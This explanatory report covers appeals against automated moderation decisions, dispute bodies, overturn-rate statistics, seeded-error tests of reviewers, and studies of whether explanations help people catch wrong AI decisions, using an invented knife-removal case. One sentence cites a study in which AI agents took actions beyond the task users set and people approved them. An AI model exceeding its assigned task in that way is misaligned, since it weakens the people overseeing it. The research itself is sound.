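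In a four-month experiment in r/pics, a Reddit community of over 29 million, appealing users were randomly assigned to AppealMod or to Reddit's usual process. About 70% of those in the AppealMod group gave up before finishing, including 91.3% of those whose appeals used toxic language. Moderators therefore saw only about 30% of that group's appeals, but they granted roughly the same number as in the other group.

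This suggests that most of the people who gave up would have lost. But equal totals do not prove that the same kinds of people won. The questions may have helped some users make a stronger case while causing others who deserved to win to give up because they lacked the time or the English. These effects could cancel out in the total.

AppealMod's questions also fit bans better than removals. Moderators assessing a ban wanted to know whether the user had reflected and understood the rules, so an appeal could succeed even when the original ban was correct. The invented seller has nothing to reflect on, so a question about past behaviour would only delay the appeal. A question about the item's purpose would give the reviewer something to check. An operator that adds questions should limit them to facts that could change the decision, and should fill in anything already in the decision record.

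### Five ways contestation can fail

A working appeal needs more than a good form. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts the barriers to appeal into five types, which the examples below adapt to the invented knife case.

- **Opacity:** the person does not know why the decision happened. The seller reads only "violates our weapons policy".
- **Explanation without evidence:** the person gets a reason but cannot verify it. The notice cites version 6, but the seller cannot open a dated copy of the rules.
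- **Evidence without a forum:** the seller has a copy of version 7 but nowhere to send it.
- **A forum without standards:** the seller can appeal, but reviewers have unlimited discretion and no published test for success.
- **Standards without remedies:** the marketplace agrees that version 7 applied but leaves the listing down.

Meta's old process doesn't quite fit any of these barriers. It gave users a forum, and some presumably had evidence, but they could not submit it. A designer using the list should add the inability to submit evidence as a separate barrier, because an operator could otherwise count an appeal button as a solution.

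Stewart argues that law and research focus on opacity but neglect evidence. He coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, housing, credit and government benefits. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after public and political pressure.

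A good explanation did not make up for a lack of access to evidence. All four challenges failed when the organisation gave a detailed explanation but no access. When challengers had access, between 92% and 94% of challenges succeeded, whatever the quality of the explanation.

The figures cannot show that access to evidence causes success, and Stewart does not claim they do. Lawyers often decline cases they cannot prove. Challengers who obtain evidence may drop the case if it reveals nothing wrong, and judges may order disclosure because a case is already strong.

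How Stewart collected and coded the cases probably widened the gap. From US regulators, he gathered consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, most of which count as successes under his definition. In borderline cases, he coded partial access if the challengers made specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. He may therefore have coded some cases as partial access because the challengers had prepared them well.

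Stewart also did all the coding alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his answer on access to evidence matched his first answer in 47. That shows he was consistent, but another reader might have disagreed with him throughout. His tables also give both 11 and 13 as the number of resolved cases that lacked access to evidence.

All six lawsuits against platforms failed, although Stewart coded each as having full access. He attributes the losses to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for their users' content. But in at least one of the cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court did not rely on Section 230. It ruled for the company because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that it aided a terrorist attack. Even so, evidence helps only if the forum can act on it. A reviewer whose instructions cover only the facts of a listing might agree that version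 7 exists and still have no authority to apply it.

### A right to test changed inputs

Stewart proposes that people who receive an adverse decision should be able to test the system themselves, a right he calls "counterfactual interrogation". They would have 30 days from the decision to request access to a separate test interface, where they could change details of their case and see whether the result changes. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision, but would not have to reveal the model's code or training data.

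In one example, an AI hiring screen rejects Maria, aged 58, because her score of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer must justify why the year matters, but it does not automatically reverse the rejection.

Stewart suggests that any of these would be enough to establish such grounds: a flipped outcome, a shift of more than 15 percentile points, a smaller shift close to the cut-off, or at least three tests that together match a known pattern of discrimination. For a yes-or-no decision such as a removal, he considers flipped outcomes and consistent patterns more suitable than percentile shifts. He puts content moderation in a middle tier, where people would get limited access or have to test through a representative.

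Under this right, the person affected chooses which change to test, whereas in an ordinary counterfactual explanation the organisation chooses. Many different changes can flip the same decision, so an organisation can pick one that is true but harmless to itself. A hiring company might tell a rejected applicant that another year of experience would have changed the decision, without mentioning that a different race would have changed it too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* therefore also recommends letting people run several queries of their own.

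How much such tests help depends on the kind of error, and the paper works through three:

- **Discrimination.** An employer's system rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, after a personality test. A query could show that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and was irrelevant to the job. If changing only an applicant's race flipped the result, that alone could be enough.
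- **A pattern that does not fit the person.** A health model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often contain little iron. This patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The counterfactual ("if you were not vegan") exposes the mistaken pattern, but only to someone with the medical knowledge to recognise it.
- **Wrong input.** A bank rejects a mortgage application because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A query might happen to reveal this, but it is quicker to show the applicant the figures on file and ask whether they are correct.

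Like the bank's error, the invented knife removal was caused by something outdated, in this case the rule. Changing the listing would not reveal that. Using the version of the system that made the decision, as Stewart requires, would even hide the fault, because a faithful copy would include the old rule.

For rule enforcement, the interface would also have to let the seller rerun the unchanged listing under the rule in force. If the outcome changed, the seller could attach it to the appeal, although showing both versions of the rule would take less work.

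Stewart's suggested limit of 50 queries would not stop people from working out a simple numerical rule, although he expects it to prevent them from mapping the system's boundaries. Someone who tests the middle of the remaining range each time can find a threshold between 1 and 50 cm, to the nearest centimetre, in about six queries. This does little harm if the marketplace publishes the threshold anyway, but it would defeat an attempt to keep it secret.

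Fifty queries can be too few for a person checking for discrimination. Being white or being a man might make no difference alone, but being both might, so a full check has to cover combinations. With one alternative value for each feature, five features have 31 combinations and six have 63, which is more than 50. Stewart proposes standard sets of 10 to 15 tests to reduce the work, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* suggests case workers who know which queries to try. Both would cost money, and neither paper tested its proposal with actual users.

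An organisation could also cheat by making its system behave better in test mode, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and penalise companies that treat test queries differently from real cases.

### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 lets the user choose any certified dispute body with the right expertise, even if they have not finished the platform's internal complaint process. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, though it may refuse to do so if a body has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. Meta's Oversight Board is separate from this system and works under its own charter.

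The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 days in a highly complex dispute. The service must be free for the user or cost only a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to cover its costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

The body cannot impose a binding settlement, so a user can win and still not get the content back. The status page should show this before the user applies, and later show the body's decision and the platform's response separately. "Decided in your favour" would mislead the invented seller if the listing were still down.

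The page should also help the seller choose a dispute body, because bodies differ in the languages, platforms and types of dispute they accept, and picking the wrong one wastes the seller's time. Once the seller has chosen, the operator can send the decision record, the appeal and the evidence together. In the knife case, these should include both versions of the rule.

Certified bodies must report each year how many disputes they receive, the outcomes and the average time taken to resolve them. Users may win some disputes without the body examining the content, so a high win rate doesn't necessarily mean that most removals were wrong. Suppose a body receives 100 disputes and rules for the user whenever the platform fails to send the content. The platform sends it in 50 cases, and the body finds 20 of those removals wrong. Users win 70% of all disputes, but the body finds only 40% of the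 removals it can examine to be wrong. A report should give both figures.

### Reading overturn rates

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Because it excludes decisions that nobody appealed, it doesn't measure how accurate the original decisions were overall, though people often treat it as if it does. Suppose the invented marketplace removes 10,000 listings in a month, sellers appeal 300 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 120. The overturn rate is 40%, but the share of all removals that were wrong could be very different, because sellers didn't appeal the other 9,700.

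To find the actual error rate, the marketplace also has to check a random sample of the 9,700 removals that nobody appealed. Suppose 5% of the sample prove wrong. If $N$ is the number of removals, $A$ the number of appeals, $R$ the number of reversals and $s$ the share of wrong removals in the sample, then:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{R + s(N-A)}{N} = \frac{120 + 0.05 \times 9{,}700}{10{,}000} = 6.05\%$$

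The error rate is about 6%, far below the overturn rate. The overturn rate also leaves out wrong removals that never reached a reviewer. These made up 485 of the estimated 605 wrong removals, so appeals corrected only about one in five.

The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size. If the marketplace checked 400 unappealed removals and found 20 wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 2.9% to 7.1% for $s$, and about 4% to 8% for the overall error rate.

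The estimated error rate also assumes that reviewers decided every appeal correctly. If all 180 removals they upheld were wrong, the rate would rise to 7.85%. If all 120 reversals were mistakes and the upheld removals were right, it would fall to 4.85%. Even these extreme cases change the rate by less than two percentage points, because so few people appealed.

The overturn rate can change even if the removals don't. If the marketplace introduces a longer form and 150 sellers with weak cases give up, reviewers might reverse the same 120 removals out of 150 appeals instead of 300. The rate would rise from 40% to 80%. AppealMod probably had a similar effect, since moderators granted about as many appeals out of a much smaller number.

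Meta's new text box could raise or lower the share of appeals that succeed. Better explanations from users may help reviewers find more mistakes, but an easier way to object may attract weaker appeals. Comparing the rate before and after March 2027 will not separate these effects. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed removals from both periods would at least show whether the original decisions had become more accurate.

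A low overturn rate can be just as misleading. If the invented marketplace's reviewers also used version 6, they would uphold every removal of a long kitchen knife, and the overturn rate for those listings would be zero. Checking a random sample would not reveal the error if the checkers used the same outdated text.

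## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong decisions

An operator can use a verification test to find out whether its reviewers would notice an outdated rule. The reviewers check a set of past decisions that includes seeded errors, which are wrong decisions the operator has added on purpose. They check some cases with the explanation and others without it. The operator then compares how many errors they catch, how many correct decisions they reverse, and how long they take.

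A display can easily improve only one of moderators' speed, accuracy and consistency, though designers often assume that explanations help with all three. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes improving all three as the main aim of generated explanations.

### Setting up the test

The reviewers should be the people who will use the display, because students or online volunteers don't know the rules as well and have no backlog. The cases should come from the operator's real queue. Reviewers should work on copies, so a mistake in the test does not put a banned weapon back on sale.

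The test should include several kinds of seeded error, because a display may expose one kind and hide another. The examples below are invented and use the same marketplace as the knife case.

| Kind of error | Seeded removal | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The record gives a blade of 20 cm, but the listing says 12 cm. | The listing beside the finding |
| Wrong rule | The model removed a sharpening stone under rule 4.2, which covers only blades. | The full text of the clause |
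| Old version | The model removed a 20 cm chef's knife under version 6. | The version in force on the day |
| Missed exception | The model had version 7 but removed a 20 cm bread knife. | The exemption, and what the item is for |

Before the test, a small panel that includes the rule's owner should agree on the right answer to every case, using dated copies of the rules. If the panel used version 6, the test would penalise any reviewer who restored the chef's knife.

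The correct decisions in the test must be chosen as carefully as the wrong ones. Suppose the model removed a listing for a 20 cm hunting knife under version 6 of the rules. Version 7 bans the knife too, so the removal should stand even though the notice cites the wrong version. Without cases like this, a reviewer could get a perfect score by reversing every removal where the version numbers differ.

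Each reviewer should see a case only once, because people judge familiar cases faster. The operator can divide the cases into matched blocks and rotate them so that each block appears with each display equally often and half the reviewers start with the old display.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual. An operator can reduce this effect by telling staff that it sometimes plants wrong decisions, mixing these into the normal queue, and blocking them from reaching real sellers.

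Reviewers should also give a reason for each reversal. A reviewer who restores the chef's knife because the photo looks harmless has caught the error by luck. The operator can report how many errors reviewers caught and how many of those they caught for the right reason.

This test measures what reviewers do. Checking whether the explanation is faithful requires tests on the system itself, and ratings of satisfaction or fairness can't replace either kind of test.

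### An invented test with 200 cases

Suppose the marketplace tests a new display that shows the two versions of the rule side by side. Reviewers check 200 removals with each display, and 40 of the 200 are wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 40 | 16 (40%) | 28 (70%) |
| Correct removals wrongly reversed, out of 160 | 8 (5%) | 24 (15%) |
| Cases decided correctly, out of 200 | 168 (84%) | 164 (82%) |

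With the new display, detection rises from 40% to 70%, but accuracy falls from 84% to 82% because reviewers catch 12 more errors and wrongly reverse 16 more correct removals. The display would look like a clear success if a report gave only detection, or a slight failure if it gave only accuracy.

The accuracy figure also depends on how many wrong decisions the operator put into the test. If $p$ is the share of decisions that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse, then:

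$$\text{accuracy} = p\,d + (1-p)(1-f)$$

In the test, $p$ is 20%. In a real workload it might be 5%, which gives:

$$\text{old: } 0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 92.25\%$$

$$\text{new: } 0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.85 = 84.25\%$$

The gap has grown from 2 points to 8. In 10,000 such decisions, reviewers with the new display would catch 150 more errors and wrongly reverse 950 more correct removals. Leaving all 10,000 removals alone would be 95% accurate, so by this measure neither display is better than no review.

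Accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. A missed wrong removal costs an honest seller income, while a wrongful reversal might put a dagger back on sale. In the 5% workload, the new display is worth using only if catching a wrong removal matters more than about six times as much as avoiding a wrongful reversal (950 divided by 150).

With these rates, reviewers are more accurate with the new display than with the old one when more than 25% of the decisions in a queue are wrong. If 40% are wrong, as in the invented marketplace's appeals, accuracy rises from 73% with the old display to 79% with the new one. The marketplace could therefore give the new display to its appeals staff and keep the old one for routine checks while it tries to reduce wrongful reversals.

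All of this assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay the same when errors become rarer, but reviewers who go hours without seeing a wrong decision may stop looking for one, which would lower both rates. An operator can check for this by repeating the test with fewer seeded errors.

Breaking the results down by kind of error helps to explain them. Suppose the 40 errors included ten of each kind:

| Kind of error | Caught with old display | Caught with new display |
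|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong rule | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Old version | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Missed exception | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Nine of the 12 extra catches come from the version comparison. If most of the wrongful reversals involve items like the hunting knife, reviewers are probably treating any change in the rule as a reason to reverse. The display could then include a question about whether the changed words apply to the item under review.

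Ten cases of each kind are too few to measure small differences, such as 7 against 8. Even the overall gain of 30 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 51 points if every judgement is independent. Judgements by the same reviewer usually aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

If the new display makes each case take 25% longer, the same staff will review 20% fewer cases per day. They would still catch 56% of the errors in the original daily caseload (80% of 70%), compared with 40% using the old display. An operator should record times for correct and wrong decisions separately, because a display may speed up easy confirmations and slow down the cases that need thought.

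### An experiment with professional moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, ran an experiment of this kind with 25 moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts from a public research dataset on hate speech, 800 with each of three displays:

- the post alone;
- the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke;
- the post with the offending words tagged by the part they played, such as the target of the abuse, a protected characteristic or a dehumanising comparison.

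In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison. The researchers randomised the order of the displays and rotated three blocks of posts among them. They told moderators that the platform was recording their times, and to judge the post and ignore whether the explanation was right.

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Quoting the rule made no measurable difference to that time (an estimated 0.02 seconds, with a standard error of 0.32). Tagging the words saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

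Individual moderators differed widely from the average. With only the post on screen, the fastest moderator took 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. The tags made nine of the 25 significantly faster and three significantly slower, while the other 13 showed no clear change. With the quoted rule, five got faster and seven got slower.

In a survey afterward, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. Most (80%) said they had looked at the quoted rule only when in doubt, and another 12% had ignored it. These moderators already knew Snapchat's policy, so they learned little from the quotation. The result is a poor reason to leave a recently changed rule off the screen.

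The study is less informative about catching wrong decisions. Of the 800 posts shown with each display, 640 broke the policy and had a correct explanation, 80 broke it but had a wrong explanation, and 80 did not break it. A moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90%. Actual scores with no explanation ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether moderators were catching errors.

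Calabrese and colleagues analysed the 80 harmless posts and the 80 with wrong explanations separately, and again found no significant change. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the tags did not lead many moderators to make false accusations. But the researchers seeded only two kinds of error. They either invented a tag or deleted one showing that the writer disagreed with the hateful words. The deletion resembles a missed exception, and neither error required moderators to spot an outdated rule.

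The explanations were also better than a real system would have produced. Human annotators made them, and the researchers manually reviewed the ones they had altered. They did this because the best published model for producing such tags had an F1 score of only about 53%. With that model, moderators might have lost time on bad tags or learned to ignore them.

The order in which moderators saw the displays also affected the results. All three moderators whom the tags slowed down had seen the tags first, and the tags tended to help more the later they were shown (correlation 0.66). The researchers suspect that everyone needed time to get used to the posts, which 48% of the moderators described as different from their usual work. Order probably doesn't account for the gain, because nine people saw the tags first, compared with eight for each of the other displays, which if anything put the tags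 at a slight disadvantage.

Another weakness is that the reference answers came from crowdworkers, while platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard. Some of the moderators' "errors" may have been better judgements than the answers in the dataset.

A pilot at Google had almost the opposite result. Thomas and colleagues had a language model pick out keywords that explained its verdict, then highlighted them for human raters on a live queue. Compared with the previous two weeks, the share of violations that raters caught rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of their violation verdicts that were correct rose by 11 points. Their speed did not change significantly.

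The two studies differ too much for one to confirm or refute the other. Google's raters had opted in to the highlights, and the study compared one fortnight with the next, so different content or the raters' extra enthusiasm could account for part of the gain. The raters also worked with more than 20 policies at once, which may have left them more room to improve than moderators who judged only hate speech.

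### Whether an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the system's answer easier for a person to check. Its standard of success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a system that answers "yes" when asked whether a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much less work than finding a path themselves.

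Many common explanations offer no such shortcut. If a system calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the whole review to learn whether the writer liked the film. If the review is actually negative, the highlighted phrase makes the wrong answer look reasonable, a case Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong". They also describe the reverse, where a bad explanation may lead the person to reject a correct answer.

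To support the theory, they list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People working with the system failed to reach complementary performance in 21 of these 24. In the other three, people reached it with the explanation, but also when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation did allow verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

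The close match between the explanations that allowed verification and those that worked is a little suspect, because Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results of the experiments were already public. Nobody measured ease of checking separately, for example by timing people. The reasoning may be circular if the best evidence that an explanation was checkable is that it worked.

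The theory is still useful for designing a display, as the maze shows. A drawn path can prove that a route exists, but a bad path does not prove that there is no other route. Similarly, a screen that shows "20 cm" beside "blades over 15 cm" proves that the invented listing broke version 6, but it can't prove that no exemption applies.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the system has to name the nearest one. They predict that showing the path to the exit it named would not help much, but showing the shortest path to each exit would. The equivalent in the knife case is to show both the rule the model applied and the rule in force.

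The theory fits the Snapchat results reasonably well. Tags show a moderator which words to check, so checking is quick, while showing a rule the moderator already knows doesn't shorten the reading. But moderators in that experiment became faster without becoming more accurate, so it supports only the part of the theory about the effort of checking.

Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, being able to check an answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. This seems right for a reviewer handling one case. A model might have removed the knife because of its photo but cited the 15 cm limit. The reviewer could still compare that limit with version 7 and reverse the removal. However, an engineer trying to prevent the next wrong removal needs to know the real cause.

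### Accepting wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting the system's decision when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that several studies have found that explanations make people agree more with a system whether or not it is right. The paper proposes measuring whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The verification test measures this for rule enforcement by counting caught errors and wrongful reversals separately.

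In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a similar problem with AI agents. People asked to approve an agent's actions often approved ones that went beyond the task they had set.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes, and prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the system. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the system turns out to be wrong in that case.

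Their objection is strongest for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, because nobody can know the answer when the decision is made. It is weaker for rule enforcement. Version 7 was already in force on 5 October, so a reviewer who upheld the removal missed a fact they could have looked up. The reviewer may not be to blame if the screen showed only version 6, but the operator needs to count the error either way.

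Overreliance is also harder to define for written explanations than for yes-or-no answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's text can be partly correct. In the knife case, the model gave the right length and clause number but the wrong version. A reviewer could sensibly accept the first two and check the third. A test that records only "upheld" or "reversed" would not show which parts the reviewer accepted and which they checked, which is another reason to ask reviewers for their grounds.

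### Explanations that state the system's rule

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) comes close to testing whether reviewers catch more errors when they know the exact rule a system followed. People without diabetes imagined having it and decided, with advice from a computer, whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. Another saw similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation.

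In an experiment with 45 participants, rules helped people name the factor that had decided the advice, but did not help them predict the advice in new situations. People who saw rules also felt they understood the system better than those who saw no explanation, but how well participants thought they understood it was unrelated to how well they did on either measure.

A second experiment, with another 45 people, used a system that was right only two-thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct rule called for more insulin above 26°C, but the system called for more only above 31°C. On a 28°C day, a rule-based explanation could therefore describe the system's threshold accurately even though the advice was wrong. The error is much like the one in the invented knife removal, where the model applied a limit that no longer held for kitchen knives.

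People with either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people without one, even when it was wrong, and they did not make more correct decisions. Practising on 18 cases with feedback had given them some chance to learn where the system erred, but nobody showed them the correct thresholds. Fok and Weld's theory would predict this result, since knowing the system's rule does not help people who have nothing to compare it with.

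The finding for rules is fragile because it was only just significant ($p = 0.049$) and depended on leaving out one participant who had followed the advice in a third of the cases. The finding for past situations was stronger ($p < 0.001$). The study found no gain in accuracy, but with groups this small it could have missed a modest one.

### Testing the wrong task

Researchers often use a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one. They commonly show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the system will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this with asking people to make the decision themselves.

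Participants looked at photos of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers with either four photos of meals it had identified as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, photos or ingredient lists, and most preferred the photos. In the real task, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, 65 of them with explanations. Most of those 65 preferred the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photos and only 48% with the lists. When the AI was right, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

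An operator relying on the proxy task would have seen no difference in performance, and one asking people who did the real task which display they preferred would have picked the worse one. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The participants were online workers judging food, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for moderators, but proxy tasks and stated preferences can probably mislead in tests with moderators too.

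The knife case shows how badly a proxy task can fail. Suppose the marketplace asks its reviewers to predict what the model will do with a 20 cm chef's knife. A reviewer who has read version 6 on the screen will correctly predict a removal. The reviewer could get every case right this way without noticing that the model was using an old rule.

Explanations raised overall accuracy in the real task from 68% to 74%. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done about as well by accepting every answer. The improvement is therefore still consistent with Fok and Weld's theory.

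Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the real task. Eight of them preferred the photos, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations. An operator that wants to hear its reviewers' reasoning should therefore hold separate sessions for this and exclude them from the measurements.

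### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write an argument for any answer, including a wrong one. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such arguments help people catch mistakes, and the results depended heavily on the task.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI answered four of the ten incorrectly. Each group of 20 people saw a different display.

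| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations made participants more likely both to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones, which is unusual. Participants who saw the explanations were more accurate than the AI alone (60%), but they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The study had no group answer these questions without AI help, so it does not show complementary performance in the strict sense.

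In an experiment with 100 people, the same kind of help did not improve overall accuracy on visual puzzles compared with showing the AI's answer alone. People who saw a language model's explanation recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate for any display, but the differences between displays were not statistically significant.

A smaller experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, so an operator that measured confidence instead of accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the explanation improved their decisions.

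The difference between the tasks fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reader can check a written argument against a written question line by line but has to match a paragraph about shapes to the picture. However, Fok and Weld list written rationales for logical reasoning among the explanations that do not allow verification. Either they were wrong about that entry, or whether people can check an argument depends on how well it is written. The second possibility would also explain why the expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from an earlier study, helped less than the language model's.

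As with the LSAT logic questions, a reviewer of enforcement decisions compares one text with another. But an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a reviewer who sees only version 6 lacks the one document that would show the error.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight factual claims each, with a language model's verdict on every claim and two source documents that participants could open on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

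The explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on a wrong verdict. People relied on it in 39.5% of cases with the explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with the explanation of uncertainty, and 35.5% with neither. The researchers had edited the explanations for consistency and length, so raw text from a model might do worse.

Participants read less when they had an explanation. In the group without one, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. This was harmless when the explanation summarised the evidence well. In the knife case, a reviewer who accepted "20 cm exceeds the 15 cm limit" might never open version 7.

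Where the documents are placed probably matters too. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies with links to outside sources, people followed 10% to 28% of the links. In their own study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The tasks differed in other ways, so the layout may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason to show the rule in force on the reviewer's main screen, already open.

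The marketplace can test this by adding a third display to its experiment that shows both versions of the rule but not the model's reasoning. If reviewers catch as many outdated-rule errors without the reasoning as with it, and reverse no more correct removals, the reasoning doesn't help them check decisions and can go behind a link.

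## Testing what affected people understand and do

A seller who receives a removal notice has more to do than a reviewer in a seeded-error test. The seller must work out what the notice means, judge whether the decision was right, write an objection if it was wrong, and decide whether to keep selling. A notice can help with one of these tasks and hinder another, so a test should report five outcomes separately.

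### Five outcomes and how to measure them

The questions below use the invented knife case.

| Outcome | Measure | Sample question or task |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Share of people who name the rule and the fact the decision relied on | "Which rule did the marketplace apply, and to what fact about your listing?" (Rule 4.2, version 6; a 20 cm blade) |
| Telling right decisions from wrong ones | Share who contest wrong decisions, compared with the share who contest right ones | "On 5 October we removed a 20 cm chef's knife and a 20 cm hunting knife. Which removals, if any, should we reverse?" (Only the chef's knife) |
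| Perceived fairness | Rating from 1 to 5 | "How fair was this decision?" |
| Later behaviour | Account records for the following weeks | Did the seller appeal, relist the knife, switch to shorter blades or stop selling? |
| Quality of the appeal | Scores from trained raters, and the reviewer's decision | "Write your appeal." (A good one states that version 7 applied, or at least that this is a kitchen knife.) |

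The understanding question should be open-ended, since a list of options would give away the rule number. Participants should keep the notice in front of them, as real sellers can. Even a perfect answer has limited value, because a seller could name version 6 and the 20 cm blade and still conclude that the removal was right.

The second outcome needs both kinds of decision. If $c_w$ is the share of people who contest a wrong decision and $c_r$ the share who contest a right one, the useful figure is the gap:

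$$G = c_w - c_r$$

Suppose that under an old notice, sellers appeal 50% of wrong removals and 45% of correct ones. Under a new notice, they appeal 60% of wrong removals and 20% of correct ones, so the gap between the two rates grows from 5 to 40 points. If 5% of removals are wrong, the overall appeal rate falls from about 45% to 22%, even though sellers appeal wrong removals more often. An operator that only counted appeals could not tell whether the new notice had informed sellers or discouraged them.

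A single fairness question mixes several judgements. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked 200 American social media users to rate the fairness of moderators' decisions in invented cases of post removal. Every case named the policy the post had broken. For racist and sexist posts, decisions with a warning averaged 4.21 to 4.26 out of 5, while those with a permanent ban averaged 3.65 to 3.83. For posts about terrorism, bans scored higher than warnings. The knife seller might accept the rule but resent the penalty, so the test should ask about each separately.

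How sellers act after receiving a notice is hard to test, because an operator can't wrongly remove real listings on purpose, and people who read an invented notice have no income at stake. A better design randomly assigns different notices to sellers whose listings the system has actually removed. A panel then reviews a random sample of those removals, without seeing which notice each seller received, and judges whether each removal was correct. The operator should restore wrongly removed listings as soon as the panel finds them.

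### Removal explanations on Reddit

The best-known field studies of removal explanations come from Reddit, where some communities explain removals and others remove posts silently. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues wrote to people within hours of their posts being removed and analysed 907 survey responses. About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed.

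About 40% said they had received an explanation. After adjusting for demographics and Reddit history, these users rated the removal as fairer than the others did, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations (standardised $\beta = 0.384$). They were also slightly more willing to post again, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations (standardised $\beta = 0.088$).

The fairness result may overstate the effect of explanations. About 42% of respondents did not know their post had been removed until the researchers contacted them, and people who had noticed the removal tended to find it fairer. The comparison did not adjust for this, so part of the apparent benefit of an explanation may come from simply learning about the removal. Moderators also chose which removals to explain, and only 8.2% of the people contacted returned the survey.

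Among people who had received an explanation, those who said it told them something new found the removal fairer ($\beta = 0.200$). It made no measurable difference whether they thought a person or a bot had sent the explanation, or whether it arrived as a comment, a private message or a tag on the post.

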